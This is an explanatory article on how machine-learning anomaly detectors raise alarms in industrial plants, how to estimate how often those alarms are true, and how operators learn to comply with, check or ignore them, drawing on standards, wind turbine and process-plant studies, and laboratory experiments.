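# How operators come to trust or ignore machine learning alarms in industrial plants

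## Plant alarms, anomaly detectors and the people who answer them

A few people run a power station, a wind farm or a chemical plant, mostly from screens. Sensors send them thousands of temperatures, pressures, flows and speeds, far more than anyone can follow, so plants use alarms to signal to a person that something is wrong and needs a timely response. Traditionally, an engineer picks a limit for each reading, and the alarm sounds when the reading passes it. Many plants now also run anomaly detectors, which use machine learning to model normal readings from past data. The software scores how far current readings depart from normal and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. It can sometimes detect a failing machine weeks before any reading reaches its limit.

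Anomaly detectors look for rare faults, so most of their alarms are false. The staff who receive these alarms learn to act on some, check others and ignore the rest. How much a plant gains from a detector depends a good deal on how well they learn this. Investigators of major process incidents have often listed ineffective alarm systems among the contributing factors, according to the International Electrotechnical Commission's international standard, *Management of alarm systems for the process industries* (2022).

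### What makes a signal an alarm

The IEC standard and its American counterpart, ISA-18.2 from the International Society of Automation, define an alarm the same way. The safety consultancy exida explains the definition phrase by phrase in *Alarm Management*. An alarm must be audible or visible, so a limit that only writes a line to a log doesn't qualify. It must go to the operator and indicate trouble, such as a broken machine or a process drifting off course. The trouble must also be of a kind "requiring a timely response", which for exida means that someone has defined the response in advance.

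An older British guide, EEMUA 191, has nearly the same definition but leaves out the timely response, as a side-by-side comparison in ABB's *Alarm Management* (2021) shows. Britain's safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), still expects every alarm to have a defined response, and expects engineers to set the alarm early enough for operators to respond before things get worse.

Many signals that plants label as alarms don't require anyone to act. ABB explains that until the 1970s, an alarm took up space on a wall panel and someone had to justify the expense. On a modern control system, an engineer can add one with a mouse click, and engineers have used alarms for all sorts of notifications. ABB gives "pump stopped" and "valve closed" as examples of messages that should not appear as alarms. These are status messages, which record normal events and need no response.

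A fixed limit alarm (the IEC term is "absolute alarm") goes off when a reading passes a set value. *OperAItor* (2026), a framework for AI agents that operate chemical processes, includes a benchmark with 22 alarms and gives the usual rule. A high alarm with limit L and margin h switches on when the reading reaches L and off only when it falls below L − h. For a bearing with a limit of 90 °C and a margin of 3 °C, the alarm starts at 90 and clears below 87, so a temperature that hovers around 90 doesn't set it off repeatedly. Engineers may add a short delay for the same reason. Alford, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2019), in *Applying alarm management*, call this a basic alarm, meaning one with a trigger value, perhaps a margin and a delay, and no further logic. Acknowledging the alarm confirms that the operator has seen it but doesn't change the bearing's temperature.

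An anomaly score measures how far readings are from normal. It becomes an alarm if it passes a threshold, reaches a person and gives that person something to do soon. Detectors tend to be weakest at giving the person something to do. An operator can cut the load when a bearing passes 90 °C, but there may be no obvious remedy for a bearing whose readings are merely unusual, and the defined response is often just "investigate".

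Under a strict reading of the standards, much of what machine learning detectors send out doesn't count as an alarm. A message to a maintenance technician is an "alert", because the technician is not the operator. As exida's *When is an alarm not an alarm* explains, the standards use "alert" for a notice of an abnormal condition that needs assessment or action but doesn't qualify as an alarm. Psychologists who study how people respond to alarms use the word "alarm" more loosely. In *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014) include remote smoke detectors and icing warnings in a cockpit. This looser sense suits anomaly detectors better, since a technician can ignore a warning as easily as an operator can.

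### How a detector turns a bearing temperature into an alarm

Bearings hold the turning shafts in gearboxes, generators and pumps. A worn bearing has more friction and runs hotter, but a healthy bearing also runs hotter under heavy load or in warm weather. A reading of 70 °C may therefore be normal at full power in July and a bad sign at low power in January. A fixed limit has to be set above the hottest healthy reading, so it misses the January case. A normal behaviour model predicts what the temperature should be under the present conditions, so that staff can watch the difference between the predicted and measured temperatures.

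Vervlimmeren, Chesterman and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable SCADA-driven failure prediction for offshore wind turbines*, built a detector of this type and tested it on about four years of data from a large wind farm off the Dutch and Belgian coast. (SCADA, or supervisory control and data acquisition, is the system that controls the turbines and records their readings.) The farm's maintenance records listed five generator failures and eight gearbox failures, and bearings had caused all eight gearbox failures.

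Vervlimmeren and colleagues needed healthy data to train their model, but none was labelled, so they used lists of failures and forced shutdowns to exclude unhealthy periods. They removed data from the four months before a major failure at one farm, or six months at another, as well as the 180 days after it and the six hours either side of each forced shutdown. They also removed impossible readings, such as a recurring 205 °C that looked like a sensor's default value. They then averaged the ten-minute readings into hourly values, trained the model on the first 3,000 healthy hours from each turbine and used the next 2,500 to tune it.

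The simplest version of the model predicts bearing temperature from conditions such as power output, wind speed and outside temperature. Training adjusts it until its predictions closely match the healthy readings. Vervlimmeren and colleagues used an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses all the signals into a smaller set of numbers and then reconstructs the original signals from them. A network trained only on healthy turbines reconstructs unusual patterns much less accurately than healthy ones.

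The next quantity is the prediction error:

error = measured temperature − predicted temperature

Suppose the turbine is running at low power on a cold night. The model predicts 58 °C and the sensor shows 70 °C, an error of 12 °C. If errors on healthy turbines rarely exceed 4 °C, this one is suspicious, even though 70 °C is well below the fixed limit of 90 °C.

Someone then has to choose a threshold. Vervlimmeren and colleagues first converted the errors into graded anomaly scores and compared each turbine's recent scores with the fleet median, assuming that most turbines are healthy at any given time. The comparison cancels out anything that raises every turbine's scores together, such as a heatwave. This let them discard up to 65% of the scores without losing the ability to predict failures. One threshold they tried was the 95th percentile of these distances from the median among turbines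 with no known failure. By construction, about one healthy hour in twenty exceeds such a threshold. A farm with 20 turbines and 16 signals on each has 320 signals, so about 16 of them would exceed it in an average hour even with nothing wrong. Designers who want usable alarms therefore require more than a single bad hour, for example an error that stays high for most of a day.

The person answering an alarm reads something like "gearbox bearing, turbine 14: 12 °C above expected for nine hours". The bearing may be wearing out, the oil cooler may have clogged, or the sensor may have drifted, and the detector alone can't tell which. The contrast between failing and healthy machines is also not very sharp. Vervlimmeren and colleagues compared the anomalies in unhealthy periods with those in healthy ones, and the ratio was at best 1.69 for generators and 1.21 for gearboxes, where 1 would mean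 no difference.

The model also learns what is normal from only 3,000 hours of data, about 125 days, so a turbine's first hot summer may well come after training has ended. Distribution shift is any change in the plant or its surroundings that makes current data unlike the detector's training data.

### Who receives the alarm, and how long they have

Control room operators have only minutes to respond to an alarm. On average an operator needs about ten minutes to assess one alarm, take corrective action and see the reading start to recover, according to the IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021); more than ten alarms in that time make an alarm flood. The operator's time runs from the alarm until an automatic protective system steps in, perhaps by stopping the machine. Part of that time is lost because the plant responds slowly to corrective action.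 If the protective system will trip in ten minutes and the bearing needs four to start cooling after the operator cuts the load, the operator has six minutes to notice, understand and act.

Analysts in a monitoring centre work under a different sort of pressure. A monitoring centre is a remote office whose staff review detector alarms from many plants and contact the plant when an alarm seems real. The bearing and generator faults that Vervlimmeren and colleagues studied develop over several days to several months, so an analyst can usually spend hours on a case or look again the next day. But one analyst may have hundreds of machines to cover, which limits the attention each machine gets. The analyst also has to phone the plant while it still has time to act, and so can't wait until the last day to be certain.

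If a fault develops slowly and the alarm comes early, maintenance staff have days or weeks to respond. They need that time to inspect the machine, order parts and choose a convenient moment to stop it. The urgency of the same bearing alarm therefore depends on who receives it. *Alarm Management* (2022), a bulletin from the US National Institutes of Health, describes the usual way to set an alarm's priority, which combines the severity of the consequences with the maximum time available to respond. A slow bearing fault scores low on time pressure in a control room but may still be the most important job on the maintenance list that month.

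### Counting right and wrong alarms

At any moment a fault is either present or absent, and the detector is either raising an alarm or silent. That gives four outcomes:

| | Fault present | No fault |
|---|---|---|
| **Alarm** | Hit (H) | False alarm (F) |
| **Silence** | Miss (M) | Correct silence (C) |

Four rates follow from the counts:

- Hit rate = H / (H + M), the share of real faults for which the detector raises an alarm.
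- False-positive rate = F / (F + C), the share of normal moments at which it wrongly raises one.
- Positive predictive value = H / (H + F), the share of alarms that are true.
- Negative predictive value = C / (C + M), the share of silent periods in which nothing is in fact wrong.

Suppose an engineer reviews 1,000 records, one per turbine per week. A bearing fault was developing in 10 of them. The detector raised an alarm in 8 of those 10, and in 50 of the 990 records with no fault. So H = 8, M = 2, F = 50 and C = 940. The hit rate is 80% and the false-positive rate is about 5%. The positive predictive value is 8/58, or about 14%, and the negative predictive value is 940/942, or 99.8%.

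Hit rate and false-positive rate describe how often an alarm sounds when the machine is faulty or healthy, which engineers often learn only later. The person on shift has to judge from the alarm or its silence, and the two predictive values describe how often each is correct. Manzey and colleagues argue that operators can learn the predictive values fairly accurately from experience, but not the hit rate and false-positive rate.

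With slow faults, the counts also depend on when the fault is judged to have begun. Vervlimmeren and colleagues treated the last four months before a failure as unhealthy at one farm and the last six at the other. By those cut-offs, an alarm five months before a failure would be a false alarm at the first farm and a hit at the second.

### Compliance, reliance, cross-checking and trust

Compliance means acting on an alarm as if it were true. A technician who gets the message about turbine 14 and books an inspection is complying. Reliance means taking no action while the alarm is silent. A technician who skips the routine temperature check because the detector has raised nothing is relying on it. In everyday English "reliance" covers both, but researchers on alarms use it in this narrow sense and call the two together dependence. In theory, operators should base compliance on the alarm's positive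 predictive value and reliance on its negative predictive value.

Strictly speaking, compliance and reliance are both differences from what the person would have done with no alarm system. If a technician was going to open the gearbox this week anyway, opening it after an alarm is not compliance. Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler used this kind of baseline in *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance*. Their student volunteers looked for a target digit in blurred images, sometimes after a red or green cue and sometimes with no cue. The researchers measured how readily each person reported a target without cues, then defined compliance as the shift in that readiness after a red cue and reliance as the opposite shift after a green one.

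Cross-checking means looking at other data before deciding whether an alarm is true. For turbine 14, that might be the vibration readings, the oil temperature or the same bearing on the turbine next door. Manzey and colleagues describe the decision in two stages. People tend to comply straight away if an alarm seems very likely to be true, and to ignore it straight away if it seems very unlikely. If they are less sure, they check first, provided there is something to check and they can spare the time from their other work.

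Trust is a person's attitude to the alarm, as distinct from what the person does. The literature does not always make this distinction, and Wiczorek and colleagues describe compliance and reliance as two types of trust. Separating the terms makes it possible to describe ordinary situations in which attitude and action differ. An operator may think an alarm is useless and still follow it every time because the site procedure requires it. A questionnaire would then show distrust, while the plant's response log would show perfect compliance. Another operator may think highly of the same alarm but leave it waiting because three other things are going wrong.

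## Estimating how often an alarm will be right

The share of an anomaly detector's alarms that will be true, called its positive predictive value, depends on its hit rate, its false-positive rate and the base rate. A supplier or a published test can give the first two, but the base rate comes from the plant. As Wiczorek and colleagues point out, Bayes' theorem combines the three numbers, so an engineer can estimate the positive predictive value before installing the detector.

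### From a false-positive rate to a month of alarms

With hit rate h, false-positive rate f and base rate p, the formula is

positive predictive value = h·p / (h·p + f·(1 − p))

Suppose a detector decides every 30 seconds whether a machine's readings are normal. It makes 2,880 decisions a day, or 86,400 in 30 days. Its false-positive rate is 0.1%. One real fault occurs in those 30 days, and the detector has a 90% chance of raising an alarm for it.

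- False alarms: 86,400 × 0.001 ≈ 86
- True alarms: 1 × 0.9 = 0.9
- Positive predictive value: 0.9 / (0.9 + 86.4) ≈ 1%

For half of the alarms to be true, false alarms would have to fall to 0.9 a month. That means a false-positive rate of 0.9 / 86,400, or 1 in 96,000.

Improving the hit rate would hardly help, because even a detector that never missed a fault would have a positive predictive value of only 1.1% here. Cutting the false-positive rate to a tenth of its current value would raise the positive predictive value to about 9%. The false-positive rate is also hard to interpret without knowing how often the detector makes a decision. The weekly turbine records in the earlier example had a false-positive rate of 5%, fifty times the rate here, but a positive predictive value of 14%, because a fault was developing in one of every hundred records.

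### When several flags make one alarm

The calculation assumes that each flag, meaning a single decision that the readings are abnormal, becomes a separate alarm. But flags tend to cluster. A stuck sensor can hold the score above the threshold for an hour, producing 120 flags but only one problem for the operator to investigate. *Formally Exploring Time-Series Anomaly Detection Evaluation Metrics* (Wagner, Nair and colleagues, 2025) therefore defines an alarm as an unbroken run of flags. If the 86 false flags come in runs of ten, the operator gets about nine false alarms a month.

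Many designers also add a persistence rule, so that the alarm sounds only after several flags in a row. How much this helps depends on whether the false flags are independent. If they are, the chance of two in a row is one in a million, so requiring two eliminates almost all false alarms. If false flags come in runs of ten, the same rule eliminates none of the false alarms. The table assumes that the hit rate stays at 90% throughout.

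| False flags arrive | Rule | False alarms in 30 days | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| In any pattern | Every flag is an alarm | 86 | 1% |
| In runs of ten | One alarm per run | 9 | 9% |
| In runs of ten | Two flags in a row | 9 | 9% |
| Independently | Two flags in a row | 0.09 | 91% |

Random sensor noise may be close to independent from one reading to the next, but the effects of weather, load changes and drifting sensors certainly aren't. Anyone who predicts a persistence rule's effect by multiplying probabilities will therefore probably be far too optimistic.

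*CARE to Compare* (Gück, Roelofs and Faulstich, 2024) uses a more flexible rule for wind turbines. A counter goes up by one for each flagged ten-minute reading and down by one for each unflagged reading, but never below zero, so scattered flags don't accumulate. The counter pauses when the turbine isn't operating normally, such as during a service visit. The alarm sounds when the counter reaches 72, which takes 12 hours if every reading is flagged, or about 24 hours if three in four are.

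Roelofs, Guevara Bastidas and colleagues (2025), in *Enabling Predictive Maintenance in District Heating Substations*, applied a similar counter to substations, the units that pass heat from a city's network into a building. They tested an autoencoder on 65 substation-weeks with no known trouble. The version they judged best wrongly flagged about 2% of the ten-minute readings, or roughly 1,300. After the counter was applied, only about three of the 65 weeks contained an alarm. However, they had tuned the model and the counter on the same events they used for testing, so results at a new site would probably be somewhat worse.

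Waiting for flags to persist delays the alarm. The counters in that study needed two to three hours of flags before they raised an alarm, so a brief fault could pass without one. The delay hardly matters for a bearing that wears out over weeks, but a control room operator with six minutes to act can't use such a rule.

### When a response is worth its cost

A low positive predictive value doesn't by itself make an alarm worthless. Let C be the cost of a needless response and B the loss that a response to a true alarm avoids, after paying for the response. Writing PPV for the positive predictive value, the average gain from responding to an alarm is

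PPV × B − (1 − PPV) × C

This is positive when

PPV > C / (C + B)

Suppose a needless inspection costs $500 (C) and catching the fault early saves $50,000 (B). Inspections then break even when 500 / 50,500, or about 1%, of alarms are true. This means they pay as long as there are fewer than 100 false alarms (B / C) for each true one. The detector in the example gives 96, so its alarms are just worth checking. Over the month, its true alarms save 0.9 × $50,000 = $45,000 on average, and its false ones cost 86.4 × $500 = $43,200. An alarm that is wrong 99 times in 100 can therefore be worth checking, but here the expected gain is only $1,800 for about 87 inspections.

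The break-even positive predictive value is different for each response. If stopping the machine needlessly costs $20,000, the value has to reach 29% before a shutdown pays. If checking the trends on a screen takes $20 of someone's time, it has to reach only 0.04%. It therefore makes sense to check the trends first. If that check rules out nine in ten false alarms and never dismisses a true one, the month costs about $1,750 in checks and $4,300 in needless inspections, and the expected gain rises from $1,800 to nearly $39,000.

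Both C and B are easy to misjudge. B should include only the loss that this alarm would avoid, which may be small if a routine inspection would have found the fault the following week. C is higher when staff are busy, because each needless check takes them away from other work, and higher still when a plant runs dozens of such detectors at once. The rule also assumes that people will keep checking, but many stop when an alarm is nearly always false.

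### What F1 and area under the curve leave out

Published tests seldom report the number of false alarms per day. Most use other scores, and most use simulated data. The most common simulator is the Tennessee Eastman process, a 1993 model of a chemical plant. *Beyond Tennessee Eastman* (Hartung, Muraleedharan and colleagues, 2026) cites a review which found that only 12% of the methods it covered had been applied to real industrial data.

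Hartung and colleagues ran 30 detection methods on the simulator and on three datasets from a pilot plant in Germany that separates liquids by distillation. Twenty-six of the methods used deep learning and four were older and simpler. The average F1 score was 0.859 on the simulator and 0.532 on the pilot plant, where no method scored above 0.718. Wagner, Hartung and colleagues had already published the pilot-plant data in *NoBOOM* (2025), along with labelled data from a running process at the chemical company BASF, so other researchers can repeat the comparison.

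Hartung and colleagues attribute the drop to the way real plants behave. Simulated faults arrive as sudden steps and last until the end of the run. In the pilot plant, faults such as clogging developed gradually, the control system partly compensated for them, and the sensors were 5 to 20 times noisier. The simulator may also be too easy a test. They mention an earlier study in which an untrained neural network scored above 0.93 on it.

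F1 combines precision, which is the positive predictive value on the test data, with recall, which is the hit rate:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision on the test data overstates how often an alarm would be right in a working plant, because between 25% and 41% of the pilot-plant test readings were anomalous, far more than would be acceptable in any working plant. Consider a detector with precision and recall both at 0.7, which gives an F1 of 0.7, close to the best in the benchmark. Out of 1,000 readings, 360 of which are anomalous, it flags 252 correctly and 108 wrongly. Those 108 come from 640 normal readings, so the false-positive rate is 17%. The pilot plant records a reading every 30 seconds, so the detector would produce about 490 false flags on a day when nothing was wrong.

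A detector that flagged every single reading would do surprisingly well too. Its recall would be perfect and its precision would equal the share of anomalous readings, which gives an average F1 of about 0.50 over the three pilot-plant datasets. The 30 methods averaged 0.532. (Hartung and colleagues used a variant of F1 that compares stretches of time rather than single readings, so the comparison is only rough.)

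The area under the ROC curve (AUC) can also mislead, because it averages over every possible threshold, including many that no plant would use. It is the probability that a randomly chosen faulty reading gets a higher anomaly score than a randomly chosen normal one. If 1% of normal readings score higher than every faulty reading and the other 99% score lower, the AUC is 0.99. But a plant that can accept a false-positive rate of only 0.1% has to set its threshold among that top 1% of normal readings, above every faulty reading, so the detector catches no faults.

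### Detection within a fixed alarm budget

In *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget*, Blakely (2026), a researcher at Argonne National Laboratory in the United States, started from the alarm load instead, fixing the false-positive rate before seeing any results and then measuring how much each detector caught. The main rate was 0.1%, or about three false alarms a day for a detector that decides every 30 seconds. A rate of 1% would have meant about 29 a day.

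The study compared 11 detectors on the Tennessee Eastman simulator, which has 53 channels of data, and on a real test loop that circulates liquid sodium and has 143. Four of the detectors were classical, including one that uses principal component analysis to learn how readings normally move together. Two were neural networks: an autoencoder and an LSTM that forecasts the next readings. The other five checked for broken statistical or causal links between channels.

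Blakely altered recordings of normal operation to imitate cyberattacks. In one disturbance a sensor drifts slowly, in another an old stretch of readings replaces the live ones, and in a third someone makes small setpoint changes that could pass for an operator's. There were nine disturbances on the sodium loop and seven on the simulator, which lacks the equipment for the other two. Each had four levels of severity. The main results are for the second level, where readings often go well outside their usual values but not far enough to trigger a fixed limit alarm.

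The table shows the share of disturbed readings that the best detector of each type flagged at the 0.1% budget, for the seven disturbances common to both processes.

| Disturbance | Classical, simulator | Classical, real loop | Neural, simulator | Neural, real loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor drift | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| Unstable control loop | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.01 |
| Loss of sensor precision | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.00 |
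| Coupled channels moved together | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.41 | 0.02 |
| Flow oscillation | 1.00 | 0.06 | 0.34 | 0.01 |
| Imitated operator actions | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.01 | 0.12 |
| Replayed readings | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The neural detectors did far worse on the real loop than on the simulator, but the best classical detector barely declined. It kept its perfect score on everything except flow oscillation and replay, and every detector had failed on replay in the simulator too. It also scored 1.00 on the two disturbances that could be produced only on the real loop.

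The classical column somewhat overstates how well any one detector would do, because it shows the best of four detectors for each disturbance, and no single detector may be best for all of them. Change-point detection, which watches how fast readings change, performed at chance when a disturbance shifted readings by a constant amount. It rated a frozen sensor as less suspicious than a healthy one, since a frozen sensor's readings don't change at all. A plant keeping only two or three detectors should choose ones that measure different things.

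The real loop also shows that a good AUC can accompany poor detection. When a disturbance pushed readings beyond anything previously observed, the autoencoder had an AUC of 0.965, but neither neural detector flagged more than 10% of the disturbed readings at the 0.1% budget.

These figures are calculated per reading, not per attack, so a score of 0.10 in the table doesn't mean that the detector misses nine attacks in ten. If an attack lasts a day and a detector flags 10% of the readings, it raises 288 flags, and somebody would very likely notice. The budget also applies to each score, so a detector that produces fewer scores raises fewer false alarms. The LSTM network has a low detection rate, but it produces only about one score for every 20 from a detector that scores each reading. At the same false-positive rate, it therefore raises about one false alarm a week rather than three a day.

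Blakely also tested a simple limit alarm. It never raised a false alarm, but it detected almost nothing until the disturbances became extreme. Even at the highest severity, its median detection rate was 0.109.

A simulator may help a plant draw up a shortlist of detectors to buy. Detectors that ranked high on the simulator tended to rank high on the real loop, but at the 0.1% budget about 22% of pairs swapped order, and Blakely doesn't claim that the association is statistically significant. The simulator can't supply the hit rate for the calculation at the start of this section.

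Several features of the study limit how far its results apply:

- The disturbances were synthetic attacks, not natural faults, and none of them adapted to the detector.
- Blakely divided the sodium loop's record into segments of varying length. Of these, 96.4% showed steady operation, and none was a startup or a shutdown. Blakely expects neural networks to do better in a plant that changes state often.
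- The test period lay inside the training period, so the false-positive rates come from data the detectors had already seen. New data could easily produce more false alarms.
- Each detector ran with one configuration, and Blakely didn't tune the neural networks' settings.
- The simulator and the loop are different processes, so some of the difference may have nothing to do with simulation.

Hartung and colleagues came to the opposite conclusion about neural networks. On each of the three pilot-plant datasets, a deep learning method had the highest F1 score, though not always the same method. These scores averaged 0.624, while the best scores from simple methods averaged 0.562. Hartung and colleagues searched for good settings for every method, which may explain part of the disagreement. They also used gradual process faults and a score with no alarm budget. Neither study settles which kind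 of detector is better in general. The more useful result for a buyer is that, in both studies, performance on the simulator was a poor guide to performance on real equipment.

### Scoring whole events

Maintenance staff care whether they got a warning before the gearbox failed and how often they were called out for nothing. Several recent papers argue for scoring detectors accordingly. *Benchmarking IoT Time-Series AD with Event-Level Augmentations* (Zhevnenko, Kovalenko and colleagues, 2026) argues that researchers should judge detectors in safety-critical settings on how reliably and how early they detect each event. Wagner, Nair and colleagues listed nine properties that a sensible score should have, such as ranking a detector higher if it raises fewer false alarms when all else is equal. They checked 37 existing scores, and none had all nine.

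The CARE score, which Gück and colleagues developed for wind turbines, mixes the two ways of counting. Their dataset has 95 stretches of data from 36 turbines, of which 44 lead up to a fault and 51 are normal. The name stands for the four things the score measures:

- Coverage: how well the flags match the anomalous readings before a fault.
- Accuracy: the share of readings in normal stretches that the detector leaves unflagged.
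- Reliability: how well it separates stretches with a fault from normal ones.
- Earliness: how much of the run-up to a fault it flags, with less credit for flags in the second half.

The final score is an average in which accuracy counts double. A detector that flags nothing or everything scores zero. Random flagging scores 0.5, and the autoencoder that Gück and colleagues tried scored 0.66.

False alarms enter mainly through reliability. If the counter reaches 72 at any point in a normal stretch, the stretch counts as one false alarm. With H hits, M misses and F false alarms, counted by stretch, reliability is

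1.25 H / (1.25 H + 0.25 M + F)

One false alarm therefore counts as much as four misses. That weighting might suit a fault-finding team with little time to spare, but people running a plant where a missed fault can injure someone would want to give misses more weight.

CARE doesn't measure the alarm load. All the alarms in a normal stretch count as one false alarm, and stretches vary in length from days to months. Nearly half of all the stretches end in a fault, whereas a turbine in service has nothing wrong with it most of the time.

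The district heating study has the same imbalance, and it reports enough to correct for it. Roelofs and colleagues tested their preferred model on 55 faults and 65 normal weeks. It detected 60% of the faults before a customer reported them, on average 3.9 days ahead, and 92% of its alarms were true. They warn that the 92% is too high for real use because faults are much rarer in practice. Their records show about 1.5 incident reports per substation per year, so the correction is simple:

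- True alarms per substation per year: 1.5 × 0.60 = 0.9
- False alarms per substation per year: 50.5 normal weeks × 3/65 ≈ 2.3
- Positive predictive value: 0.9 / 3.2 ≈ 28%

The detector is the same and only the base rate has changed. The 28% estimate is rough because it depends on three false alarms. With two, it would be 37%, and with four, 22%. It also assumes that ordinary weeks are as quiet as the ones Roelofs and colleagues picked out as normal. Still, 28% is respectable for this kind of alarm, and would easily justify a utility making a phone call or looking at the data.

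### Getting the numbers for a particular plant

The false alarm count is the easiest to obtain. The engineer runs the detector silently on recent data it wasn't trained on, applies the persistence rule, and counts the alarms in periods when the machine was healthy. This measures false alarms per month directly, without assuming that flags are independent. A very low rate takes a while to confirm. To be 95% sure that a detector with a decision every 30 seconds has a false-positive rate below 1 in 96,000, the engineer needs about 288,000 decisions on a healthy machine with no false flags, which takes 100 days. It takes longer if the flags cluster.

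The hit rate is harder to estimate because faults are scarce. The large wind farm that Vervlimmeren and colleagues studied had 13 major generator and gearbox failures in about four years, and many plants have fewer. A detector that caught nine out of ten past faults might have a true hit rate from about 55% to nearly 100%. When most alarms are false, this uncertainty doesn't change the positive predictive value much. It has a larger effect on the expected number of missed faults, so a plant that plans to cut back its routine inspections needs a much better estimate of the hit rate.

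The base rate comes from maintenance records, and errors in it distort the calculation the most. In the example at the start, one fault a month gave 96 false alarms for each true one, just under the limit of 100 for a $500 inspection to pay for itself. If the fault occurs only once a year, there are nearly 1,200 false alarms for each true one, and the same inspection costs far more than it saves. The calculation is worth doing with both the most likely base rate and the lowest plausible one, and worth repeating after any major change to the plant.

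## Predicting how operators respond to false alarms and misses

A detector whose alarms are usually false can still pay for itself, but only if people keep responding to them. After repeated false alarms, people often respond more slowly or stop responding. Psychologists call this the cry-wolf effect, after a 1984 book by Breznitz on the psychology of false alarms. An engineer who has estimated an alarm's predictive value can use experiments on the effect to roughly predict how staff will respond.

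### Ignoring alarms and matching them

In a 1995 laboratory study described by Manzey and colleagues, Getty and colleagues varied the share of alarms that were true and timed people's responses. People mostly responded quickly when at least 39% of alarms were true, but slowly at 25%, the lowest share tested.

Bliss and colleagues counted how often people responded to alarms that were true 25%, 50% or 75% of the time. Most people responded to roughly the share of alarms they believed to be true, which psychologists call probability matching. Only about one in ten answered every alarm when 75% were true or none when 25% were true.

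Matching is a poor strategy for someone who can't tell true alarms from false ones. If 30% of alarms are true, a person who ignores them all is right 70% of the time, while a person who responds to a random 30% is right only 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 58% of the time. If a miss would be much worse than a false alarm, the best strategy is to answer every alarm. Matching also means failing to act on most of the faults a good detector catches. The detector in the weekly turbine records caught 80% of bearing faults, and 14% of its alarms were true. A crew that responded to a random 14% of its alarms would act on only about 11% of the faults.

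### What people do when they can check

Manzey and colleagues ran four experiments in which 256 students played the operator of a chemical plant. Participants did mental arithmetic to order chemicals while an automatic system inspected containers of product, about six a minute. A green light meant that a container was good, and a red light meant that it was faulty. The participant then had five seconds to send the container for rework or let it pass.

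Manzey and colleagues kept the system's hit rate at 80% and its false-positive rate at 40%, and varied only the base rate, from 5% to 81% of containers. This gave five groups with predictive values of 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%. Participants practised on 100 containers, with a buzzer after each wrong decision, and then saw the system's true record. They earned two points for each correct decision and lost two for each error, whether it was a miss or needless rework.

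In the first experiment, 56 students had no way to check a container. At predictive values of 70% and 90%, 16 of the 21 participants responded to nearly every alarm. At 50% and below, 16 of the 35 ignored more than 90% of alarms, another 16 answered some and ignored others, and three answered them all. These differences were not visible in the group averages. The group with a predictive value of 10% responded to about 16% of its alarms on average, which looks like matching, but most of its members ignored nearly all of them. A plant's average response rate could likewise combine the rates of one crew that answers every alarm and another that answers none.

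Ignoring the alarms was also the best way to earn points at any predictive value below 50%, because both kinds of error carried the same penalty. The cry-wolf effect can therefore be a sensible response to a bad alarm, at least when a miss is no worse than a false alarm.

The second experiment let 80 other students check whether an alarm was true. Checking took about eight seconds, during which they couldn't order chemicals, and always revealed whether the container was faulty. These students almost never ignored alarms. Even when 90% of alarms were false, nobody ignored more than nine in ten, and most people checked nearly every one. Bliss had found a similar difference in a review of earlier experiments with predictive values between 50% and 75%. At most 12% of participants went to an extreme when they could check, compared with up to 52% when they couldn't.

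Manzey and colleagues then made checking harder. In the third experiment, a check took about 14 seconds, but the 60 participants checked only slightly less often, and just three ignored more than 80% of alarms. In the fourth, another 60 students had the original eight-second check but also had to exchange coolant by opening and closing valves in the right order. This extra work had a larger effect. When the alarms' predictive value was 10%, participants now ignored most of them, and three of the 12 participants ignored more than 90%.

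The most common responses were:

| Predictive value | No check possible | Check possible | Check possible, extra task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Ignore | Check | Ignore |
| 30% | Ignore all or answer some | Check | Check |
| 50% | Answer some | Check | Check |
| 70% | Comply | Check | Comply |
| 90% | Comply | Comply | Comply |

Manzey and colleagues had expected people to check alarms most when 50% were true, because that leaves the most doubt, and to check equally little when 10% or 90% were true. But in the second experiment, the group whose alarms were 90% true mostly complied without checking, accepting a 10% chance of needless rework. The group whose alarms were 10% true faced the same chance of missing a faulty container if they ignored an alarm, yet they checked nearly every alarm. This caution lost them points. Going by the pay rates, eight seconds of ordering chemicals was worth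 roughly one point, while checking an alarm that had a 10% chance of being true gained only 0.4 points on average over ignoring it. Manzey and colleagues suggest that the chemical plant story may have made misses seem worse than the points implied. Another possibility is that people find it easier to excuse a mistake made by following an alarm than one made by ignoring it.

Real checks are seldom as informative as the one in these experiments. A technician who looks at the vibration readings for turbine 14 may still not know whether the alarm is right. Manzey and colleagues say it is not yet known how much doubt a check must remove before people behave this way.

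### How responses change with experience

*Navigating Imperfect Automation* (Schuler, 2024), a University of Michigan doctoral thesis, includes a meta-analysis of 22 studies of people who worked with an imperfect alarm while doing another task. For each rise of 10 percentage points in an alarm's predictive value, people complied without checking about 7 points more often and cross-checked about 5 points less often. Below a predictive value of around 70%, where the two trend lines meet, people cross-checked more often than they complied without checking. However, the figures on cross-checking alarms come from only three articles, and 70% is at best a rough guide.

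The meta-analysis averages behaviour over whole experiments, which hides any learning during them. Schuler therefore ran an experiment with 125 students, who each completed 100 ten-second trials as a drone operator. They used a joystick to hold a drifting target in place while an automatic aid indicated whether a set of images contained a threat. They could check the images themselves only by leaving the joystick task. Nobody told them how reliable the aid was, but they learned after each trial whether they had been right.

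The table compares how each group of 25 responded to alarms in the first 25 trials and the last 25.

| Predictive value | Complied without checking | Ignored without checking | Checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18% | 26% → 6% | 8% → 36% | 66% → 59% |
| 33% | 32% → 18% | 5% → 28% | 63% → 54% |
| 46% | 15% → 29% | 0% → 5% | 85% → 65% |
| 57% | 30% → 53% | 5% → 7% | 65% → 40% |
| 67% | 34% → 54% | 2% → 2% | 65% → 44% |

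Everyone checked a lot at first. With experience, the groups with the worst alarms ignored them more often, and the groups with the best alarms complied more often. Most of the change happened in the first half of the session.

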